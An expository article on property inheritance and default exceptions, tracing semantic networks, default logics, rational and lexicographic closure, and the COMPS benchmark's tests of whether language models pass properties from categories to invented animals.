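# Property inheritance and default exceptions in language model knowledge

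## Passing properties from a category to its members

Property inheritance is the inference that a member of a category has a property because the category has it. Robins are birds and birds have feathers, so robins have feathers. Psychologists have studied this inference in people since the late 1960s, and designers of databases and knowledge-based programs build it into their systems. Since about 2020, researchers have also tested it in language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. A model that handles inheritance well attributes a category's properties to its members, but not to members that are exceptions.

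In a small example hierarchy, animals breathe, and birds are animals that have feathers and fly. Robins and penguins are birds, but penguins do not fly. A category link, which much of the literature calls an IS-A link, is a statement that one kind belongs to another, such as "penguins are birds". An exception is a subkind or an individual that lacks a property its category has by default. Penguins are an exception only to flying in this example, so a reasoner that stops treating them as birds will correctly conclude that they do not fly but will fail to infer that they have feathers.

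Inheritance mainly reduces how much has to be stored and learned. Suppose that 100 kinds of bird share 20 properties. Listing every property under every kind takes 2,000 entries, while storing the 20 once under "bird" and giving each kind a category link takes 120. An exception for the penguin takes one more. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic point out that a person who had to learn separately that Scottish terriers have skin, livers and four-chambered hearts might never get around to learning about Airedales. Inheritance also applies to new kinds. In another of their examples, a friend acquires a "muffelet", a new kind of dog, and one can infer at once that it has four legs and probably barks.

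### The semantic network of 1969

The best-known early model of inheritance grew out of Ross Quillian's attempt to write a computer program that understood language. Bell and Quillian (1969) describe the memory format in *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*. Each concept is a list of pointers. The first leads to the concept's "superset", which is a more general concept. For example, the entry for Joe Smith points to "man", "man" to "person", and "person" to "animal". Any further pointers lead to properties that narrow the superset down to the concept. Each concept needs only one node, so every entry that uses "bird" points to the same place. Much of the knowledge in such a memory is therefore implicit. For instance, no entry contains the fact that robins have feathers, so a routine has to derive it from other entries. Bell and Quillian offered the format both as a practical way to store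 facts in a computer and as a theory of human long-term memory.

Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins tested the theory on people in 1969. Their network stores each property at the most general node to which it applies, so breathing is stored at "animal", and feathers and flight at "bird". Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a teaching text, describes how the network is searched. The search starts at the node for the subject of the sentence and moves up one category link at a time until it finds the property. For "a robin can fly", it moves up one link from "robin" and finds flight at "bird". For "a robin can breathe", it has to move up two links, to "animal".

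Exceptions are stored directly on the lower node. If "does not fly" is stored at "penguin", a search for whether penguins fly ends there, before reaching the general fact about birds. A search for whether penguins have feathers finds nothing at "penguin", moves up to "bird", and returns yes. The entry "flies" stays unchanged at "bird", and the penguin's own entry takes precedence only because the search reaches it first. This is an early and rather mechanical version of specificity, the principle that information about a narrower kind overrides information about a wider one. Later networks and logics had to define specificity more carefully.

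Collins and Quillian reasoned that if crossing a link takes time, people should need longer to confirm a property stored higher up. Participants read short sentences, such as "a canary can sing" and "a canary has skin", and pressed one button for true and another for false. Response times rose by about 75 milliseconds for each link between the sentence's subject and the stored fact. The increase was about the same for sentences about category membership ("a robin is a bird") as for sentences about properties.

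Collins and Quillian predicted response times only for true sentences, because they thought people could reject a false sentence in too many different ways for the model to predict the time. "A penguin can fly" is false, so their timing result is evidence about how people retrieve a property from a higher category, but has little bearing on how an exception overrides that property.

Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, review studies from the 1970s and 1980s that challenged even the evidence about the climb. Typicality and frequency also affected response times, and when experimenters controlled for such factors, the predicted faster responses to properties stored lower in the network could disappear. People even confirmed that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirmed that it is a bird, although the network places "animal" further from "chicken".

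Murphy and colleagues later tested whether people form and use such hierarchies under ideal conditions. They taught subjects made-up categories so that prior knowledge could not help. Response times did not fit the network in three of the four experiments, but they did in the fourth, where subjects learned the hierarchy by memorizing pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store facts in a hierarchy and retrieve them by inference, but find it difficult and avoid it when they can. A correct answer to "do robins breathe?" is thus poor evidence that a person inferred it, since they may have stored the fact about robins directly, and the same ambiguity arises in tests of language models.

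A network can pass properties from a category to its members without explicit links between them. Rogers and McClelland credit Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 model as the earliest they know of that did this. In Hinton's network, a concept is a pattern of activity across many simple units. Similar concepts have similar patterns, and a property learned for one concept carries over to others in proportion to the overlap. A robin gets feathers because its pattern resembles those of other feathered things. Language models are also neural networks, and nobody writes a node for "bird" into them. Penguins are difficult for any system of this sort because the overlap with other birds that correctly gives them feathers also favors the conclusion that they fly, and whatever the network learns about penguins in particular has to counteract that.

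### Conclusions that further information can remove

Logicians call reasoning monotonic when added information never removes a conclusion. "All birds fly" and "Pip is a bird" imply that Pip flies, whatever else one learns. If one then learns that Pip is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, it also follows that Pip does not fly, which contradicts the first conclusion. Strict inheritance, in which whatever holds of a category holds of every member, is monotonic in this sense.

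Ordinary reasoning about birds is non-monotonic, which means that added information can remove a conclusion. Someone who knows only that Pip is a bird will reasonably conclude that Pip flies and has feathers. On learning that Pip is a penguin, they will drop the conclusion about flight and keep the one about feathers. Conclusions that can be lost in this way are called defeasible. They come from default inheritance, in which a member inherits a property of its category unless more specific information blocks it. Collins and Quillian's network works this way, since a query about whether penguins fly returns yes until someone enters "does not fly" at "penguin", and no afterwards.

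A test therefore has to check the conclusion both before and after the exception is introduced. A reasoner that inferred nothing from "Pip is a bird" would never make a mistake about penguins, but it would not be doing default inheritance either.

English usually expresses defaults with generics. A generic is a generalization without a quantifier (no "all", "most" or "some"), and it stays true despite exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't fly, while "all birds fly" is false because of them. The difference matters when writing test questions because it can change the correct answer. If a prompt asks a model to accept that all birds fly and that penguins are birds, and then asks whether penguins fly, the valid answer is "yes", even though the first premise is false. If the prompt says "birds fly" instead, "yes" is a mistake for any reasoner that knows about penguins.

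### Putting the question to a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. One way to question a model uses those probabilities directly. The tester writes a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one element, and checks which of them the model finds more probable. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, built a large collection of such pairs, among them "a robin can fly" and "a penguin can fly". They score only the property phrase, given the words before it, and count the model as correct when

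log p(can fly | a robin) > log p(can fly | a penguin).

The log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given all the text before it. The scored words are the same in both sentences, so a sentence does not score lower merely because "penguin" is a rarer word than "robin". Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the inequality holds, and guessing would yield 50%. The measure is comparative, so a model passes if it assigns flight a slightly lower probability for penguins than for robins, even if both probabilities are fairly high.

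The other way is to prompt the model for an answer. Older tests of this kind had the model fill in a blank. Misra and colleagues object that a blank normally takes a single word, and that "Ravens can ___" has many correct completions, so the result depends on which one the tester had in mind. A yes-or-no question such as "Do penguins fly?" avoids both problems and also works when a developer releases a model's text but not its probabilities. But the answer can change with the wording of the question, or with whether the model writes out intermediate steps first. Results from the two methods are not interchangeable, because a model could rank the robin above the penguin and still answer "yes" for both.

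With any of these methods, it can be unclear whether a model has inferred a familiar animal's properties or memorized them. Text about robins often describes them flying, so a model may favour "a robin can fly" without inferring it from "bird". Testers usually address this by using a nonce word, an invented word about which the model should have no stored knowledge. Misra and colleagues compare "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with a version in which the wug is a penguin. They use four invented words (wug, dax, blicket and fep) equally often, so that the oddities of one word do not determine the result. They also tested a new set of words, because the original four appear in published research that a model may have learned from. Murphy and colleagues similarly invented categories for their human subjects, because some people might have memorized that whales are mammals instead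 of inferring it.

Using a nonce word still leaves a possible shortcut. "Robin" appears in the prompt a few words before "fly", and the association between them might be enough to decide the comparison. Misra and colleagues therefore also built a harder version that adds a second animal to the context as a distraction.

The wug example also draws on two sources of information, the model's weights and the prompt. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain whatever the model has learned about robins. The prompt supplies facts for the particular test. A tester can rely on the weights for the category link or state it in the prompt, and can do either for the property.

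| Test item | Category link | Property of the category |
|---|---|---|
| A robin can fly. | in the weights | in the weights |
| A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | in the prompt | in the weights |
| Mammals have belly buttons. Do whales? | in the weights | in the prompt |
| Daxes can fly. A wug is a dax. Can a wug fly? | in the prompt | in the prompt |

In the first row, recall and inference give the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which one the model used. The second row is the COMPS arrangement. A model may fail there because it cannot carry the property over to the wug or because it never learned that robins fly, so Misra and colleagues look for correct behaviour on the wug in cases where the model already preferred the robin in the plain pair. The belly-button item follows an earlier test called Leap-of-Thought, which, as they describe it, gives the model the property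 but not the link between whales and mammals. In the last row, the prompt contains all the necessary facts, so the item tests whether the model can reason with them.

An exception can also come from either the model's training or the prompt. A model asked whether penguins fly can recall from training that they do not. If the prompt says "Birds fly. Wugs are birds. Wugs do not fly," asking whether wugs fly tests little more than copying. The task is harder if the prompt adds that daxes are wugs and asks whether daxes fly, because the model has to apply the fact about wugs over the conflicting, more general fact about birds. It should still infer that daxes have feathers, which it can get only from what it has learned about birds.

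## Strict and default inheritance in networks and logics

Grading answers about wugs and daxes requires a rule for what follows from facts that have exceptions. Logicians and AI researchers have proposed several rules since about 1980. All of them let robins inherit feathers, but they give different results for penguins. Some give the same result on whether a penguin flies but different results on whether it has feathers. This section compares them using the same bird example, in which Pip is again a penguin.

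### Strict inheritance in a description logic

A description logic is a formal language for defining categories and the relations between them. Engineers use these languages to write ontologies, which are machine-readable descriptions of the categories in a field such as medicine. Giordano and Gliozzi (2018), in *Reasoning about exceptions in ontologies*, use sets to define the meaning of statements in ALC, a standard description logic. An interpretation consists of a set Δ of individuals and a subset of Δ for each category name. "Penguin ⊑ Bird" is true in an interpretation if everything in the set for Penguin is also in the set for Bird, a relation called subsumption. The set for ¬Flies contains everything in Δ that is not in the set for Flies. Penguin(pip) is true if the individual pip is in the set for Penguin. A statement follows from a theory if it is true in every interpretation in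 which the whole theory is true.

Strict inheritance needs no extra rules in this logic. If robins are a subset of birds, and birds are a subset of feathered things, then robins are a subset of feathered things. Robin ⊑ Feathered therefore follows from Robin ⊑ Bird and Bird ⊑ Feathered, and adding more statements cannot change that.

For penguins, the theory contains Penguin ⊑ Bird, Bird ⊑ Flies and Penguin ⊑ ¬Flies. The first two statements put every penguin among the things that fly:

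Penguin ⊆ Bird ⊆ Flies.

The third puts every penguin outside that set:

Penguin ⊆ Δ \ Flies.

Nothing can be both in a set and outside it, so

Penguin ⊆ Flies ∩ (Δ \ Flies) = ∅.

Under the theory, no penguins can exist. The theory is still consistent, because many interpretations with robins and no penguins satisfy it. But the empty set is a subset of every set, so the theory also entails that all penguins have feathers, that no penguins have feathers, and that all penguins are fish.

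Adding Penguin(pip) makes the theory inconsistent, because Pip would have to be a member of the empty set. Every statement then follows from the theory, including that robins have no feathers, so it is useless even for questions about other birds.

An engineer can restore consistency by replacing Bird ⊑ Flies with a statement that all birds other than penguins fly. It then follows that robins fly only if the theory also includes a statement that robins are not penguins. Nothing follows about whether a bird of unknown kind flies. The engineer also has to edit the statement again for ostriches and kiwis. Because the logic is monotonic, it cannot derive "Pip flies" from "Pip is a bird" and later withdraw it.

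### Reiter's default rules

Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, adds rules to ordinary logic that apply only while nothing contradicts them. The rule for flight is

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x).

The part before the colon is the prerequisite, the part between the colon and the slash is the justification, and the part after the slash is the conclusion. The rule lets us conclude that x flies if x is a bird and it is consistent to suppose that x flies. Reiter called a rule normal if its justification and conclusion are the same, as they are here.

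An extension is a set of conclusions that the rules jointly support. With normal rules, one can build an extension by starting from the known facts and applying one rule at a time, along with ordinary logic, until no rule can add anything. Applying the rules in a different order may produce a different extension.

Suppose that "penguins do not fly" is also a normal default rule. Pip is a penguin and therefore a bird, so the prerequisites of both flight rules hold. If the bird rule goes first, the result is "Pip flies", which contradicts the justification of the penguin rule and prevents it from applying. If the penguin rule goes first, it prevents the bird rule from applying in the same way. Pip therefore has two extensions:

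- Pip is a penguin and a bird, has feathers, and flies.
- Pip is a penguin and a bird, has feathers, and does not fly.

Pip has feathers in both extensions, because nothing contradicts the rule about feathers. The conflict over flying therefore does not affect whether Pip has feathers. Default logic gives no reason to prefer the second extension, because it does not give the penguin rule priority for applying to a more specific class than the bird rule. The conflict depends on "penguins do not fly" being a default. If it were a strict statement, "Pip does not fly" would follow before any default rule applied, and only the second extension would remain.

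Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo found that normal defaults often interact in unwanted ways, as Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, recounts. Their remedy was the semi-normal default, whose justification demands more than its conclusion. The amended bird rule is

Bird(x) : Flies(x) and not Penguin(x) / Flies(x).

It cannot apply to Pip, so only the extension without flight remains. It still applies to a robin, because nothing contradicts the assumption that the robin is not a penguin. That assumption needs no proof, which is an advantage over the amended statement in the description logic.

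However, somebody still has to write each exception into the more general rule. Etherington's *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems* uses a network about molluscs in which exceptions have their own exceptions. Molluscs normally have shells, cephalopods are molluscs that normally do not, and the nautilus is a cephalopod that does. The rule for molluscs therefore needs an exception for cephalopods, and the rule for cephalopods needs one for the nautilus.

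Lehmann also objects to semi-normal defaults in principle. He wants reasoning to satisfy rational monotonicity, which requires a conclusion to survive new information unless the reasoner already had grounds to presume that information false. In the bird example, the amended rule yields "Pip flies" from "Pip is a bird", but it does not yield "Pip is not a penguin", because it only checks that this is consistent with what the reasoner believes. Learning that Pip is a penguin therefore removes the conclusion about flight without contradicting anything the reasoner had concluded. A person who reasons "it's a bird, so it flies" would presumably also assume that it isn't a penguin.

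### Specificity in inheritance networks

In David Touretzky's inheritance networks, which he set out in *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems* in 1986, the preference for the narrower category comes from the hierarchy itself. The network contains positive links, such as "birds fly", and negative links, such as "penguins do not fly", and all of them allow exceptions. An argument is a path along the links. Pip has one path to flying and one to not flying:

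Pip → penguin → bird → flies

Pip → penguin → does not fly

An obvious method is to trust the shorter path, much as a search in Collins and Quillian's network stops at the nearest answer. It works here, but Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions*, show that it fails once a network contains a true but redundant link. Their example is Clyde, a royal elephant, where elephants are grey but royal elephants are not. Adding the direct link "Clyde is an elephant" puts Clyde two links from both grey and not grey. Adding "Pip is a bird" would likewise create a path to flying as short as the path to not flying. The extra link adds no information about Pip, so it should not change the answer.

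Touretzky therefore replaced the number of links with what he called inferential distance. Penguin is closer to Pip than bird is because a path leads from Pip through penguin to bird. Adding a direct link from Pip to bird does not change this, since the path through penguin remains. The path from penguin to not flying then overrides the path from bird to flying. This is called the principle of specificity, or the penguin principle. Pip still inherits feathers because no path contradicts Pip → penguin → bird → has feathers.

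Researchers still disagreed about what counts as more specific. Suppose Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. On Touretzky's definition, the fact that royal elephants are not grey does not override the path through African elephants, because royal elephants are not on that path, so Clyde's colour is ambiguous. Erik Sandewall objected that African elephants are grey only because elephants are, so the exception for royal elephants should still apply.

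Touretzky and colleagues answer with a network of the same shape. Marines and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, chaplains typically do not, and George is a marine chaplain. Sandewall's rule implies that George does not drink beer, but most readers will be less sure of that than of Clyde's colour, and would want to know how much beer marines drink. The two networks differ only in their labels, so if readers are right to treat them differently, no rule based only on the links can match their judgment in both cases. This is a good reason to keep such cases out of a test with a single answer key.

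### The Nixon diamond

Specificity cannot settle a conflict between categories when neither contains the other. The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both. A shortest-path method returns either an arbitrary answer or the contradiction that Nixon is and is not a pacifist.

A credulous reasoner, such as Touretzky's original system, builds two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism, as in the definition that John Horty, Richmond Thomason and Touretzky published in 1987. Touretzky and colleagues found sceptical algorithms simpler and more efficient because they compute only one extension. Both approaches treat the case as ambiguous, so a test that accepts only "yes" or "no" cannot record the answer that either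 would give.

A sceptical reasoner must also decide what to do when one unsettled conclusion affects another. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, that football fans typically are not, and that Nixon is a football fan. Under the 1987 definition, the reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, so it has no argument that he is anti-military. The path through football fans is then unopposed, and the reasoner concludes that he is not anti-military. One could object that Nixon might be a pacifist, and that this doubt should carry over to his view of the military. A reasoner that accepts this objection draws no conclusion about either his pacifism or his view of the military.

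There is some disagreement about what passes from a category to its members. In Touretzky's system, the reasoner works downwards from the category, whereas in the 1987 definition it builds an argument upwards from the individual. The direction matters when arguments about the category conflict. Suppose puffins are seabirds, and a network contains equally good arguments for and against seabirds being tame. A credulous reasoner working downwards gives puffins the same answer as seabirds in each extension. One working upwards can also produce an extension in which seabirds are tame and puffins are not, although the network contains nothing special about puffins. Touretzky and colleagues consider agreement between a category and its members desirable, but note that a reasoner working upwards can sometimes reach a conclusion where one working downwards cannot.

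### Brachman's objection about definitions

Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, argues against letting every property be cancelled. A system that allows this can easily represent an elephant with three legs, but he claims it cannot represent a composite description, whose meaning depends on its parts and how they fit together.

A triangle is a polygon with three sides. If a system treats having three sides as only a default property of triangles, a user can enter a square as a triangle with an exception for the number of sides, and the system has no grounds to reject it. The system also cannot recognize a three-sided polygon as a triangle, because having the typical properties of a category does not make something a member. It therefore cannot work out category links from definitions, and a person has to enter every link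 by hand.

The objection doesn't apply to defaults about flight, since nobody defines a bird as something that flies. But it implies that "penguins are birds" and "birds fly" need different kinds of link. Horty and Thomason (1988) responded with a theory of networks that contain both kinds, in *Mixing Strict and Defeasible Inheritance*. If the link from penguin to bird is strict, anything that is not a bird cannot be a penguin. The link from bird to flying is only a default, so an animal that does not fly may still be a bird.

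### Rational closure and the drowning problem

Defeasible description logics combine strict subsumption with defaults in a similar way. Giordano and Gliozzi use a version with an operator T that selects the typical members of a category. T(Bird) ⊑ Flies means that typical birds fly, while Penguin ⊑ Bird remains strict. Each interpretation orders the individuals in its domain by typicality, and T(Bird) contains every bird for which no other bird is more typical.

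The operator alone does not produce much inheritance. From T(Bird) ⊑ Feathered and Robin ⊑ Bird, it does not follow that typical robins have feathers, because in some interpretations every robin is an odd bird. Rational closure, which Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, defined for propositional logic, deals with this by taking everything to be as typical as the theory permits. The version for description logics starts from these statements:

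- Robin ⊑ Bird
- Penguin ⊑ Bird
- T(Bird) ⊑ Flies
- T(Bird) ⊑ Feathered
- T(Penguin) ⊑ ¬Flies

The procedure ranks categories by how exceptional they are. It first treats every default as though it had no exceptions and checks which categories could still have members. Birds and robins could, so they have rank 0, but penguins would have to both fly and not fly. The procedure then drops the defaults about rank 0 categories. Penguins have rank 1 because a penguin that does not fly is consistent with everything that remains, namely the strict statements and the default about penguins.

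One can rank narrower descriptions, such as "penguin that flies", in the same way. For a category C that can have members, the default T(C) ⊑ D belongs to the rational closure if

rank(C) < rank(C ⊓ ¬D).

The symbol ⊓ means "and", so the condition requires a C without property D to be more exceptional than a C in general. The bird example gives the following ranks.

| Possible conclusion | Rank of the category | Rank of a counterexample | In the closure? |
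|---|---|---|---|
| Robins have feathers | 0 | 1 (a robin without feathers) | Yes |
| Penguins do not fly | 1 | 2 (a penguin that flies) | Yes |
| Penguins have feathers | 1 | 1 (a penguin without feathers) | No |

A robin without feathers violates a default about birds, so its rank is 1. A flying penguin violates the default about penguins, which is still in force after the first round, so its rank is 2. A penguin without feathers has the same rank as one with feathers, because the default about feathers was dropped along with the default about flight. The closure therefore contains neither "penguins have feathers" nor "penguins have no feathers".

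In the drowning problem, an exceptional category loses all the default properties of the wider category, including those unrelated to the exception. Judea Pearl called this the blocking of property inheritance. His System Z has the same defect, as *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) illustrates with a penguin's wings. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* adds the case of yellow penguins. Penguins are odd birds, so some caution about their other bird properties may be reasonable, but nothing suggests that a yellow penguin is an odd yellow thing. Even if yellow things are normally easy to see, rational closure does not support the conclusion that yellow penguins are, because penguins have rank 1 and a default of rank 0 does not apply to them, whatever it is about.

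Apart from this, rational closure handles the example well. Lehmann and Magidor note that it implies that green birds fly and black penguins don't, so irrelevant colours don't affect the conclusions. It also implies that birds are typically not penguins, which Reiter's amended rule did not. Its ranking gives more specific rules priority, so the rule for birds doesn't have to list penguins as an exception.

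Lehmann and Magidor were aware of the missing inheritance and defended it. They considered it safer to infer too little, because one can always add what is missing. Suppose that most Swedes are blond and tall, and that Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure yields no conclusion about his hair. If most short Swedes later turn out to be blond, one can add that statement. But suppose the system had inferred that Jon is blond, and only half of short Swedes turn out to be. Their language cannot express the true statement "half of short Swedes are blond", and the statement that would cancel the inference, "most short Swedes are not blond", is false.

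The argument is sound for a language with only positive defaults, but it leads to a lot of duplication. If penguins are an exception to one of 20 properties that birds share, somebody has to enter the other 19 again for penguins.

### Lexicographic closure

Lehmann later traced the disagreement to two readings of a default. On the prototypical reading, "birds fly" means that typical birds fly. A penguin is not a typical bird, so neither "birds fly" nor "birds have feathers" gives any information about it. On the presumptive reading, "birds fly" means that one should presume any bird flies unless there is evidence to the contrary. Penguins are then still presumed to have feathers, because evidence that they do not fly is not evidence about their feathers. Lehmann considers rational closure correct for the prototypical reading and offers lexicographic closure for the presumptive one.

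Lexicographic closure keeps the ranks but also counts how many defaults each possible case violates. It compares cases first by the number of violations at the highest rank, and moves to the next rank only to break a tie. In the bird example, the default about penguins has rank 1 and the two defaults about birds have rank 0. A penguin could be any of the following:

| Possible penguin | Rank 1 defaults violated | Rank 0 defaults violated |
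|---|---|---|
| Does not fly, has feathers | 0 | 1 |
| Does not fly, has no feathers | 0 | 2 |
| Flies, has feathers | 1 | 0 |
| Flies, has no feathers | 1 | 1 |

The flying penguins violate more defaults at rank 1 than the other two cases, which rules them out. Of those two, the one with feathers violates fewer defaults at rank 0, so it is the best case, and the closure contains both "penguins do not fly" and "penguins have feathers". Rational closure leaves feathers undecided because it compares cases only by the highest rank at which they violate a default, and the first two rows tie on that measure.

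The repair makes the result depend on how the facts are worded. Lehmann shows with abstract letters that adding a statement that already follows can remove a conclusion. The same can happen with the penguin. If typical birds fly and have feathers, it follows that typical birds fly if and only if they have feathers. Adding this as a third default about birds creates a tie. A flightless penguin with feathers now violates two defaults of rank 0, the one about flight and the new one. A flightless penguin without feathers also violates two, the ones about flight and feathers. Whether the penguin has feathers is therefore undecided again. Rational closure does not change when one adds a statement it already contains. Lehmann considers this sensitivity probably a drawback, but one that any presumptive reading has.

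Computation is also harder. A category may be able to satisfy many equally good sets of defaults, and a default belongs to the closure only if every such set supports it. Giordano and Gliozzi point out that the number of sets can grow exponentially. Their alternative, the skeptical closure, builds a single set by working down from the highest rank and stops at the first rank whose remaining defaults conflict. In their example, birds have nice feathers and fly, penguins have black feathers and do not fly, and baby penguins do not have black feathers. Under the skeptical closure, baby penguins correctly inherit nice feathers from birds and flightlessness from penguins, but not black feathers.

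The skeptical closure is faster but does less well when a conflict resembles the Nixon diamond. Suppose students are typically young and typically pay no taxes, while employees typically do pay taxes. For an employed student, the two tax defaults conflict, and the skeptical closure discards the whole rank, including the default that students are young. This is a milder form of the drowning problem. Lexicographic closure keeps the default about age because it holds whichever tax default is kept.

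*Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (2019) lists relevance closure and inheritance-based closure as repairs alongside lexicographic closure. Inheritance-based closure draws on networks like Touretzky's. *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (2018) singles it out because it avoids the drowning problem and remains efficient in a simple description logic.

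### Lifschitz's benchmark problems and the predictions

With so many systems available, researchers needed common test cases. Vladimir Lifschitz presented a list of benchmark problems at a workshop in 1988, and *The Modal Logic Z Applied to Lifschitz's Benchmark Problems* (1993) describes their purpose as a standard for judging the possibilities and limits of a theory of non-monotonic reasoning. Each problem gives some assumptions in English and the conclusion that a theory should reach. Those on default reasoning and inheritance include the following:

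- **A single default.** Blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is not on the table. B should be on the table.
- **Irrelevant information.** The assumptions are the same, except that B is also red. B should still be on the table.
- **Two defaults.** Heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red. A is not on the table and B is not red. B should be on the table, and A should be red.
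- **An unknown exception.** Heavy blocks are normally on the table, but at least one of the heavy blocks A and B is not. Exactly one of them should be off the table.
- **A chain of categories.** Animals normally do not fly, birds are animals that normally do, and ostriches are birds that normally do not. Ostriches should not fly, other birds should, and other animals should not.
- **Overlapping categories.** Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Quakers who are not Republicans should be pacifists, and Republicans who are not Quakers should not be.

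The problem with two defaults requires an inference that rational closure does not allow. Under rational closure, a heavy block that is off the table is exceptional, so it loses the presumption that it is red, just as the penguin loses the presumption that it has feathers. Lexicographic closure gives the expected answer. Rational closure does reach the expected answers for the chain of categories and for the Quakers and Republicans. As with nonce words, a language model should have no stored knowledge of blocks A and B.

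For the bird facts, rational closure, lexicographic closure and a network with specificity agree on whether robins have feathers and whether penguins fly. They differ only on whether penguins have feathers.

The table below gives each system's answers. "Open" means that neither the property nor its absence follows. The strict row assumes that the theory names no actual penguin, and its last entry treats both statements about pacifism as strict. In the row for amended default rules, only the bird rule is amended.

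| System | Does a robin have feathers? | Does a penguin fly? | Does a penguin have feathers? | Is Nixon a pacifist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict description logic | Yes | Both yes and no follow, since no penguin can exist | Both yes and no follow, for the same reason | The theory is inconsistent |
| Reiter's default logic, normal rules | Yes | Yes in one extension, no in the other | Yes | Yes in one extension, no in the other |
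| Reiter's default logic, amended bird rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes in one extension, no in the other |
| Touretzky's credulous network | Yes | No | Yes | Yes in one extension, no in the other |
| Sceptical network of 1987 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |
| Rational closure | Yes | No | Open | Open |
| Lexicographic closure | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

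## COMPS: inheritance by an invented animal, with and without distraction

In all the systems compared above, robins inherit feathers from birds. COMPS, short for "conceptual minimal pair sentences", tests a similarly uncontroversial inference, that if a wug is a robin, then a wug can fly. In 2022, Misra and colleagues used COMPS to test 22 language models released between 2018 and 2021. The models did fairly well when the text contained one invented animal. When it contained two, their average accuracy fell to between 47% and 59%, depending on sentence order, compared with 50% for guessing.

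### Which animals have which properties

To mark the answers, Misra and colleagues needed to know which things have which properties. They started from property norms, which are lists of the properties people mention when they describe a thing. Barry Devereux and colleagues had published a large set, the CSLB norms, in 2014. For that set, 123 people listed properties of 638 everyday concepts.

People leave out many properties when they describe things. The participants mentioned "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals, and "has teeth" for 45 of the 67 concepts that might have them, omitting buffalo and kangaroos. Other researchers had treated every unmentioned property as false, which penalized models for correctly attributing breathing to most animals. Misra and colleagues filled these gaps by hand for 521 of the concepts and 3,645 properties.

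The gaps would have been especially harmful in a test of inheritance. People may omit breathing, for example, because animals in general breathe. An answer key without such properties would penalize a model for extending them from the category to its members.

### Choosing the animal that lacks the property

Each COMPS item compares a concept that has a property with one that lacks it. For each property, Misra and colleagues took up to ten concepts that have it and used four methods to match each one with concepts that lack it. The table shows the matches for the zebra and the property "has striped patterns".

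| Basis of the choice | How it works | Concept without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | The closest concept in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories | Horse |
| Property norms | The concept with the largest share of properties in common | Deer |
| Co-occurrence | The concept whose name appears in the most similar contexts in ordinary text | Giraffe |
| Random | Any remaining concept that lacks the property | Bat |

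The random choices are often easy. One item pairs a lion with tea for "is a mammal", and another pairs a bear with a bottle for "can breathe". A model can get both right if it can roughly tell animals from other things. Choosing between a walrus and a shark for "is a mammal" takes more specific knowledge.

Accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the two concepts were similar. The highest accuracy on any of the three similarity-based choices was 76%, by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The lowest accuracy on the random choices was 71%, by EleutherAI's GPT-Neo 125M, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters.

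Misra and colleagues also counted how often a model preferred the right concept to all four alternatives. Guessing would succeed 0.5⁴ of the time, or 6.25%. GPT-J, again the best model, scored 53%. So the models had incomplete knowledge of the facts they would need for the inheritance items.

### The three subsets and the score

The base subset contains 49,280 pairs of plain sentences about real things. For the other two subsets, Misra and colleagues used only the 13,888 pairs about animals, which cover 152 animals and 944 properties. One introduces an invented animal as a kind of real animal. The other adds a distractor, a second invented animal that belongs to the kind without the property. The distractor comes either before the sentence about the first invented animal or between that sentence and the conclusion.

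The score is again the log-probability of the property phrase. In the hardest version, a model is correct if

log p(has hooves | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep)

is greater than

log p(has hooves | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a wug).

The table gives GPT-J's scores for one set of matched items. A score closer to zero means a higher probability. Where the sentences differ, the correct word comes first.

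| Subset | Sentences | Score with the correct word | Score with the wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A (horse / dog) has hooves. | −3.829 | −4.963 |
| Invented animal | A fep is a (horse / dog). Therefore, a fep has hooves. | −2.153 | −3.392 |
| Distractor before | A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a (fep / wug) has hooves. | −2.919 | −2.895 |
| Distractor between | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a (fep / wug) has hooves. | −3.616 | −3.092 |

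GPT-J passes the first two items and fails the last two, the third by a very small margin.

With the distractor, a model can't pass just by associating "horse" with "hooves". In the last two rows, both texts contain "horse" and "dog" and are identical up to the final "fep" or "wug". To pass, the model has to use the information about which invented animal is the horse.

Nine of the 22 models, from the GPT-2 family and from EleutherAI, process text from left to right, so the score can be calculated directly from their predictions. The other 13, from the BERT, ALBERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa families, use the words on both sides of a gap, and most were trained to fill in missing words. For all 13, Misra and colleagues approximated the score with a standard method that hides the words of the phrase in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to them.

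### Accuracy with one invented animal and with two

Averaged over the 22 models, the results were as follows.

| Subset | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base, animals only | 67.1% |
| Invented animal | 68.9% |
| Distractor before | 59.2% |
| Distractor between | 47.2% |

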